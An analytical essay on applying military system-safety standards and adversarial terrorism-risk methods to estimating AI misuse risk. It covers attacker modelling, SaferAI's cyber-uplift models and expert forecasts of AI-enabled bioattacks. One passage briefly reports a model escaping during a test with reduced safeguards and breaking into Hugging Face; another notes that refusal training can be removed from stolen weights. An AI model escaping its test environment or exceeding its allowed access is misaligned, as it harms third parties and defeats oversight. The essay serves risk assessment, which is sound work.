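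Khlaaf recommends the standard as a basis for assessing AI because it covers whole systems, while many older techniques cover failures of single components. She argues that safety begins with harm from a system that meets its specification, which seems to conflict with the standard's word "unplanned". But she defines a hazard more broadly, as a condition that can result in a system producing harm, so she uses the standard's process without its restriction to unplanned events.

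In one of Khlaaf's examples, a language model writes biased text that harms some groups more than others. She rates the severity as Critical, since radicalisation or discrimination might injure several people, and the probability as Occasional. In the military matrix, that combination is a Serious risk. She took the severity scale from earlier work that adapted MIL-STD-882E to language models. The scale easily covers mental injury and discrimination, which suggests that the method can accommodate new kinds of harm. The probability rating is the weak point, and she leaves the methods for estimating it to future research.

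If "unplanned" means unplanned by the owner, even the original definition covers a weapons builder who gets help from a commercial model. The model works and the user gets what he wants, but the developer did not plan the resulting deaths. An analyst can therefore record the hazard without inventing a fault, whereas ISO 26262 would not allow a hazard to be recorded without one. The same reading excludes a government's use of its own model to attack an enemy's computers, just as it excludes a shell that hits its target.

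The rules for accepting risk apply to AI even better. Under MIL-STD-882E, somebody must accept the risk of each test for the exact hardware and software in use. The user representative at a test comes from the organisation responsible for the people and equipment exposed. OpenAI reduced its models' safeguards for the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. A comparable rule would have required a named executive to accept the risk of an escape beforehand, at least if the company knew an escape was possible. Hugging Face would still have had no say, because nobody can ask every company on the internet to agree to a test. A government testing unit might have to represent those companies.

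The standard's treatment of software transfers less well. It classifies software partly by its autonomy and its command and control authority, which makes sense for a program that steers a missile. An AI agent that can run code might also rate high, but a chatbot that only answers questions controls nothing and would probably rate low, even if its answers could help someone make a pathogen.

Authorisation works for weapons because the armed forces know who their users are, train them, give them orders and can put them on trial. A launch code proves that someone has permission, which is all that needs to be checked. OpenAI can do something similar when it restricts GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers. But a general chatbot has millions of users with permission to ask about chemistry, and a code can't prove why one of them is asking. The developer also can't use the same approach as a fuze, which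 relies on conditions that are unlikely to occur by accident, because an attacker can type the same words as a student.

Someone also chooses a shell's target before firing it, and a lawyer can ask whether that choice was lawful. When a model explains how to find flaws in software, no one at the company has chosen a victim, and the user may not have chosen one yet. The armed forces can leave intended harm out of system safety because they decide whom to harm through a separate process. An AI developer that copied this exclusion would have no such process.

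Finally, guards can count shells and lock the storehouse. A permissive action link is a lock built deep inside a nuclear weapon, so a thief who steals the weapon also takes the lock, and tampering may disable the bomb. Refusal training is the only lock that comes with a model's stolen weights, and a thief who damages his copy while removing the training can start again with a fresh copy.

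## Estimating the probability of harm when an adversary decides

A reliability engineer can estimate how many valves will stick next year, but nobody can use the same methods to estimate how many chatbot users will try to grow a pathogen.

Suppose a company owns 10,000 valves of one type, and 20 of them stick in a year. The best estimate of the failure rate is 0.2% per valve per year, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12% to 0.31%. The estimate is this good because the company has many nearly identical valves, and because next year's heat, pressure and maintenance will be much like this year's. It also helps that publishing the estimate doesn't change how often the valves stick.

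People who plan attacks meet none of these conditions. They are few, and a lone fanatic has little in common with a government laboratory. Thirty years without a certain kind of attack is still compatible with a rate of one every ten years. What attackers are able to do can also change within a day, when a new model is released or a jailbreak is shared. Attackers can also read what developers publish, so a developer that reports its safeguards are weakest in chemistry has told them where to start.

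The problem is less severe for common crimes. Fraudsters send so many phishing emails that last year's number is a reasonable guide to next year's. The problem is worst for rare catastrophes, which most capability thresholds address.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials had to decide which bridges, ports and power stations to protect. Many of them used a simple formula:

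$$R = T \times V \times C$$

Threat, $T$, is the probability of an attack. Vulnerability, $V$, is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and $C$ is the consequence of a success. If a bridge has a 1% chance of being attacked in a year, an attack has a 20% chance of succeeding, and a success would kill 50 people, the risk is $0.01 \times 0.2 \times 50 = 0.1$ deaths per year. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues uses the same three quantities for misuse of a language model.

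Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. Suppose a storehouse has a guard on half of all nights. Burglars succeed 20% of the time when he is there and 80% of the time when he isn't, so the average vulnerability is 50%. With ten burglaries a year, the formula predicts five successes. But burglars who watch the building will come only when the guard is away, and eight of the ten will succeed. In general,

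$$E[TV] = E[T]\,E[V] + \text{Cov}(T, V)$$

and the covariance, which the formula leaves out, accounts for the other three. A developer makes the same mistake if it multiplies the number of harmful requests by its safeguards' average miss rate.

Cox also points out that risks calculated this way can't properly be added together. If a gang will rob one of two similar shops, the calculation assigns half the risk to each, so a better lock on one appears to halve the total. In practice the gang robs the other shop. Cox prefers models with two levels, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each defence and then chooses the defence for which that response does the least damage.

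### What an attacker can find out

A forecast of what attackers will do can also prove false because attackers respond to it. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who sees the ranking avoids the top two, because the defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work. He chooses the middle one, so the attacks that the experts considered most likely never happen. A less confident attacker might instead treat the experts' opinion as advice and attempt whatever the experts think would work best, in which case even a random ranking would come true.

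Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can do his own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, he has the resources for only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, and either would kill a million people. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker cares only about success, so under a conventional analysis the defender should expect plan B and prepare only for that.

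Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether plan B would work. If it would, he uses it. If it wouldn't, he falls back on plan A. The expected number of deaths if the defender has prepared only for B is

$$0.6 \times 100{,}000 + 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 180{,}000$$

but only 144,000 if she has prepared lightly for both. Brown and Cox also consider an attacker whose research tells him nothing useful, and one who can check both plans and prefers A if both would work. Their assumptions give these expected deaths:

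| What the attacker can find out | Defender prepares only for B | Defender prepares lightly for both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies can choose the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss, which here means preparing for both. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, called robust optimisation. With this choice, she accepts 60,000 more expected deaths if the attacker turns out to know nothing useful. She must also decide which attackers to consider. An AI developer who always planned for a brilliant, well-funded weapons builder might never release a capable model, but leaving out such an attacker would ignore the main danger.

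Past records can mislead a defender too. Brown and Cox invented these figures for two types of attack:

| | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with type B, and type A looks more dangerous in the totals only because the elite prefer it. A defender who has only the totals will strengthen her defences against type A, and if this pushes the elite towards type B, more attacks will succeed. A language model could also increase the number of successful attacks by giving ordinary attackers some of the elite's skill, and she could not foresee this from the totals.

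### The 2008 review of the US bioterrorism assessment

Brown and Cox had both examined a real assessment of this kind as members of a National Research Council committee (2008). The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. Its analysts built an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step from the decision to attack to the casualties. Experts supplied a probability for every branch, including the terrorists' choices of target and pathogen.

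The National Research Council concluded that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Terrorists watch what defenders do and choose whatever best serves their aims, so analysts should model that decision instead of asking experts to guess its result. The Council recommended that nobody base decisions on the Department of Homeland Security's assessment until the department had corrected it.

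Some of the faults had nothing to do with adversaries. The calculation for repeated attacks was mathematically wrong. The disease models required data that didn't exist for any of the pathogens. DHS reported only relative scores, without the constant it had used to scale them, so outsiders couldn't check the results. The committee still considered probability well suited to the uncertain parts of the problem, and it advised DHS to simplify the experts' task by asking them for single probabilities.

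Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, explain the committee's view with an analogy. Before September 2001, experts using the DHS method would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to airliners as weapons. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have produced a tiny risk. This argument is weaker than it looks, because if there are 1,000 equally likely combinations of target and weapon, their small risks still add up to the correct total. The better objection is that the combinations aren't equally likely, because the attacker chooses the one he thinks will work.

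The committee described three ways to model that choice. Analysts can draw a decision tree that treats the terrorist's moves as decisions and only factors such as the weather as random. They can use a three-stage model in which the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and responds, and the defender then limits the damage. Or they can use game theory, with random consequences to allow for luck.

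DHS (2008) had already written a technical reply to a draft of the review. When the final version appeared, DHS promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* to adopt all "credible, substantiated" advice, which left it free to reject the rest. Parnell and colleagues say the department refined its next assessment, in 2008, but not in ways that would have changed the committee's opinion.

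Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the probabilistic approach in 2010, and Brown and Cox wrote their paper partly in response. Ezell and colleagues argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, whether it concerns a terrorist attack or a pump failure, and that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of risk. Intelligence agencies study terrorists' aims and abilities, so analysts have some evidence for their estimates. Ezell and colleagues also doubted that any single method would be enough.

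They are right that a probability can describe uncertainty about a person, as burglary insurance shows. The committee's alternatives also need information about what terrorists want and believe, and much of it would have to come from the same experts. But Brown and Cox are right that a defender can't assume the probability of attack will stay the same when she changes the defences. An expert's estimate may therefore describe the present risk reasonably well but still be a poor guide to which defence would reduce it most.

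### Rating the attack or the attacker

Some security standards do not use estimates of how many attacks there will be. ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard for the cybersecurity of road vehicles, has analysts rate how feasible an attack is instead. In one of its methods, they give an attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. An attack with more points is harder to carry out.

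Suppose that defeating a car's remote lock takes an expert (6 points) up to a month (4) and requires restricted information (3), easy access to the car (1) and specialised equipment (4). The total is 18, which the example scale in the standard's annex rates as medium feasibility. If a language model let someone merely proficient (3) do the same work in a week (1), the total would fall to 12 and the feasibility would rise to high. The analyst can therefore record the model's uplift without estimating how many car thieves there are. However, the rating does not account for whether anyone wants to carry out the attack or how often thieves attempt it.

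IEC 62443, the security series for industrial control systems, defines its security levels by the kind of attacker they should stop. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations. Level 2 protects against deliberate attackers with simple means and few resources, level 3 against sophisticated attackers with moderate resources and knowledge of control systems, and level 4 against similar attackers with extensive resources and strong motivation. Unlike IEC 61508's safety integrity levels, these levels have no failure rates.

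An AI developer could make the same kind of claim, and Clymer and colleagues do when they limit their safety case to novices with less than \$30,000. A red team with the same budget and skills can test that claim. But a capable model may let a level 2 attacker work like a level 3 attacker. A factory that was secure against the attackers it was designed to stop could then become insecure because another company released a new model.

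### Twenty attempts a year

The National Research Council also advised DHS to drop the stage of the event tree that estimated how often terrorist groups begin an attack, calling it "a distracting embellishment". Without that stage, the tree estimates the risk given that someone attempts an attack.

An example with invented numbers shows what this leaves out. Suppose 20 people a year attempt a certain attack, and a model raises each one's chance of success from 1% to 3%. The number of additional successful attacks is

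$$20 \times (0.03 - 0.01) = 0.4 \text{ per year}$$

or two every five years. But perhaps nobody knows the number of attempts to within a factor of ten either way:

| Attempts per year | Additional successful attacks per year | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 25 years |
| 20 | 0.4 | 2.5 years |
| 200 | 4 | 3 months |

The uplift of 2 percentage points is the same in every row, and a developer can in principle estimate it with trials and red teams. That estimate is enough to compare two safeguards against the same attackers, because the number of attempts multiplies both results equally. It also concerns the part of the problem that the developer controls most directly.

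The risk per attempt is not enough to decide how much the attack matters. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained that the government's assessment relied on capabilities and paid little attention to what was known about terrorists' intentions. The assessment therefore didn't show how worried to be about bioterrorism compared with other threats, including ordinary infectious disease. The same is true of a developer's report that gives only the risk per attempt. Safety engineers who deal with hundreds of risks often round probabilities to the nearest factor of ten, as the former ExxonMobil engineer notes in MIRI's review, so precision is not the main problem here. But the table spans a factor of 100, which could be the difference between a risk a company would accept and one that would make it shut a plant.

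### When the model or safeguard changes the number of attempts

The example assumes that 20 people try whether or not the model exists. Adversarial risk analysis, which David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks set out in 2009, removes this assumption. The defender writes down the attacker's decision as she thinks he sees it, including his options, his chance of success, how much he values success and what he would give up to make an attempt. She doesn't know these values, so she describes each with a probability distribution, draws many sets of values from the distributions, and works out what the attacker would do in each case. The share of cases in which he attacks is her estimate of the probability of an attack.

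Suppose that 200 people are considering the attack, and that each will try if his chance of success $p$, multiplied by the value of success $v$, exceeds the cost $c$. For a defence $d$, the expected number of attempts is

$$N(d) = 200 \times P\left(\frac{c}{v} < p(d)\right)$$

If the developer thinks that $c/v$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.1, then 10% of the 200 will try when the chance of success is 1%, and 30% will try when it is 3%. A safeguard that lowers the chance to 2% gives the last row of this table:

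| | Chance of success | Attempts per year | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1% | 20 | 0.2 |
| Unprotected model | 3% | 60 | 1.8 |
| Protected model | 2% | 40 | 0.8 |

The unprotected model now adds 1.6 attacks a year instead of 0.4, because it attracts more attackers as well as helping each of them. The safeguard also prevents more attacks, 1.0 a year instead of the 0.2 it would prevent if the number of attempts were fixed at 20.

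The result depends on where the discouraged attackers go. If another company offers an equally capable model without safeguards, all 60 may use that one, and the safeguard prevents nothing. It also depends on what attackers believe. If a model that is useless for weapons work has a reputation for being good at it, 60 people may try with the old 1% chance of success. That would produce 0.6 successful attacks a year, three times as many as before, so exaggerated claims about a model's dangers could themselves do some harm.

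All of these numbers follow from the invented distribution of $c/v$, and real attackers may not weigh costs so carefully. The developer can't learn what attackers want from this method, but it is useful because she has to state her assumptions about them and can then see how much changing those assumptions affects the answer.

### SaferAI's models of cyber misuse

SaferAI, a nonprofit research organisation, has tried to estimate all of these quantities for cyberattacks, starting with one of them in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation (2025)*. Researchers invited 20 experts, four of whom dropped out or left early, to judge how a model's ability to solve hacking exercises would affect a criminal group's chance of developing and deploying malware. The results suggested that the models of the time might raise the likelihood of success by 5–10%.

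*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds on this with models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage in dollars. Because the factors are multiplied, if AI raised each by a quarter, the expected damage would rise by a factor of about 2.4.

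They divide an attack into steps, such as getting into a network, running malicious code and encrypting the files. The attacker needs all of them, so the chance of success is

$$P(s) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1})$$

where $s_i$ means that step $i$ succeeds. With five steps at 70% each, the attack succeeds 17% of the time. If AI raises each step to 80%, it succeeds 33% of the time. A modest improvement at every step can therefore matter more than a large one at a single step.

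Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks to connect these factors with what a model can do. Cybench consists of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench consists of 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Experts imagined a model that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty, and estimated each factor for attackers who had it. A new model's score can then be used to estimate its risk without questioning the experts again, at least until models can solve every task.

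The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts worked on only one of the nine attacks, in which criminals hold a small company's data to ransom. Even this required 50 estimates from each expert, followed by a discussion and a second round. For the other attacks, the researchers used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they told to answer as five different experts. One human expert checked the model's estimates of uplift for implausible values.

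In seven of the nine cases, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. It was significantly higher again with an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained most of the increase, and neither amateurs nor skilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

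The human experts' and the language model's probability estimates differed by only 6% on average. But the language model's estimates for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. For the ransom attack, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's. Nobody knows which estimates are closer to the truth. If the human experts' are, the results for the other eight attacks are probably too low.

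These models address some of the criticism of threat × vulnerability × consequence because they let the number of attackers rise with the AI's capability. However, experts still supply that number, rather than deriving it from a model of what attackers want. SaferAI also assumes that all attackers use the AI and have full access to its dangerous abilities. The estimates therefore resemble the frequency of harm from a reactor with no safety function, and a developer would still have to work out how much its safeguards reduce them. The estimates of risk without AI are better supported because they use past cases and threat reports, and ransom attacks are common enough to leave a record.

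### Forecasts of AI-enabled biological attacks

There is no comparable record for engineered epidemics. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, published a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records. Respondents estimated the yearly probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of expert virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. With stronger safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, the median fell to 0.4%.

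Over ten years, a yearly probability of 0.3% adds up to about 3%, and 1.5% to about 14%. The gap between the yearly figures is 120,000 times Buhl and colleagues' example limit, although that limit was for an event that kills only 1,000 people. The survey covers everyone's models together, while the limit applies to one developer, but even a ten-thousandth of the gap would exceed that limit.

That difference may not measure uplift. An expert who imagines a world with such capable AI may also imagine other changes, such as cheaper laboratory equipment, and include their effects in the answer. Passing the test may also be a weak sign of danger. Most of the experts expected AI to pass only after 2030, but a model had matched the virologists by April 2025. The laboratory trial with 153 novices that summer found no clear benefit from AI on its main measure. An expert who learned of both results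 might reasonably lower the 1.5%.

### How far to trust the experts

Psychologists have found that people estimating probabilities tend to give ranges that are too narrow, stay too close to the first number they hear, and struggle to distinguish one in 10,000 from one in a million. Some of these problems appeared in SaferAI's study. An expert who disagrees with most of the group should probably be less certain, but the correlation between disagreement and stated uncertainty varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One participant estimated that AI would reduce a factor to a third of its starting value, apparently because they had overlooked that value.

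Even a careful answer is easy to misread. Experts usually report the value they think most likely, which can be far below the average. Murray and colleagues convert their answers about quantities with the formula

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest possible values and $m$ is the most likely one. For an expert who thinks that 20 attackers is most likely but that there could be anywhere from 10 to 200, the average is 48. A developer who used the "best guess" of 20 would underestimate the expected harm by more than half.

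Brown and Cox go further and say that experts' predictions about combatants and political leaders are slightly less useful than random guesses, citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on political forecasting. In Tetlock's later tournaments, though, some people consistently forecast such events well. Most of those questions had answers within about a year, but an epidemic with a yearly probability of 0.3% happens about once in 330 years, so nobody can learn in time whether the forecasters were good at predicting it.

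The main argument for asking experts anyway is that a developer can't avoid judging how likely harm is. A company that releases a model because it would not "significantly help" weapons builders has made a judgement about how much harm will follow, but in a form that nobody can check. Murray and colleagues hope that specific numbers will let experts find out exactly where they disagree, but MIRI's reviewer knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate of the risk that remains after its precautions. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that the technology changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form.

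Developers can make the estimates more trustworthy by adding questions whose answers will soon be known, such as the number of ransom attacks next year, and giving more weight to the experts who answer them accurately. This would expose some experts who are not good at predicting catastrophes, though it would not prove that the accurate ones are.

They can also check whether the uncertainty affects the decision. As Brown and Cox observe, information that can't change a decision has no value. In the example with 2 to 200 attempts, suppose the developer will accept at most 0.01 additional attacks a year. The model exceeds this limit even with 2 attempts, so the experts don't need to agree on the number. If the limit is 1 a year, the model is acceptable with 20 attempts but not with 200. The developer then has to either learn more about the attackers or strengthen the safeguards enough that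 the model would be acceptable with 200.
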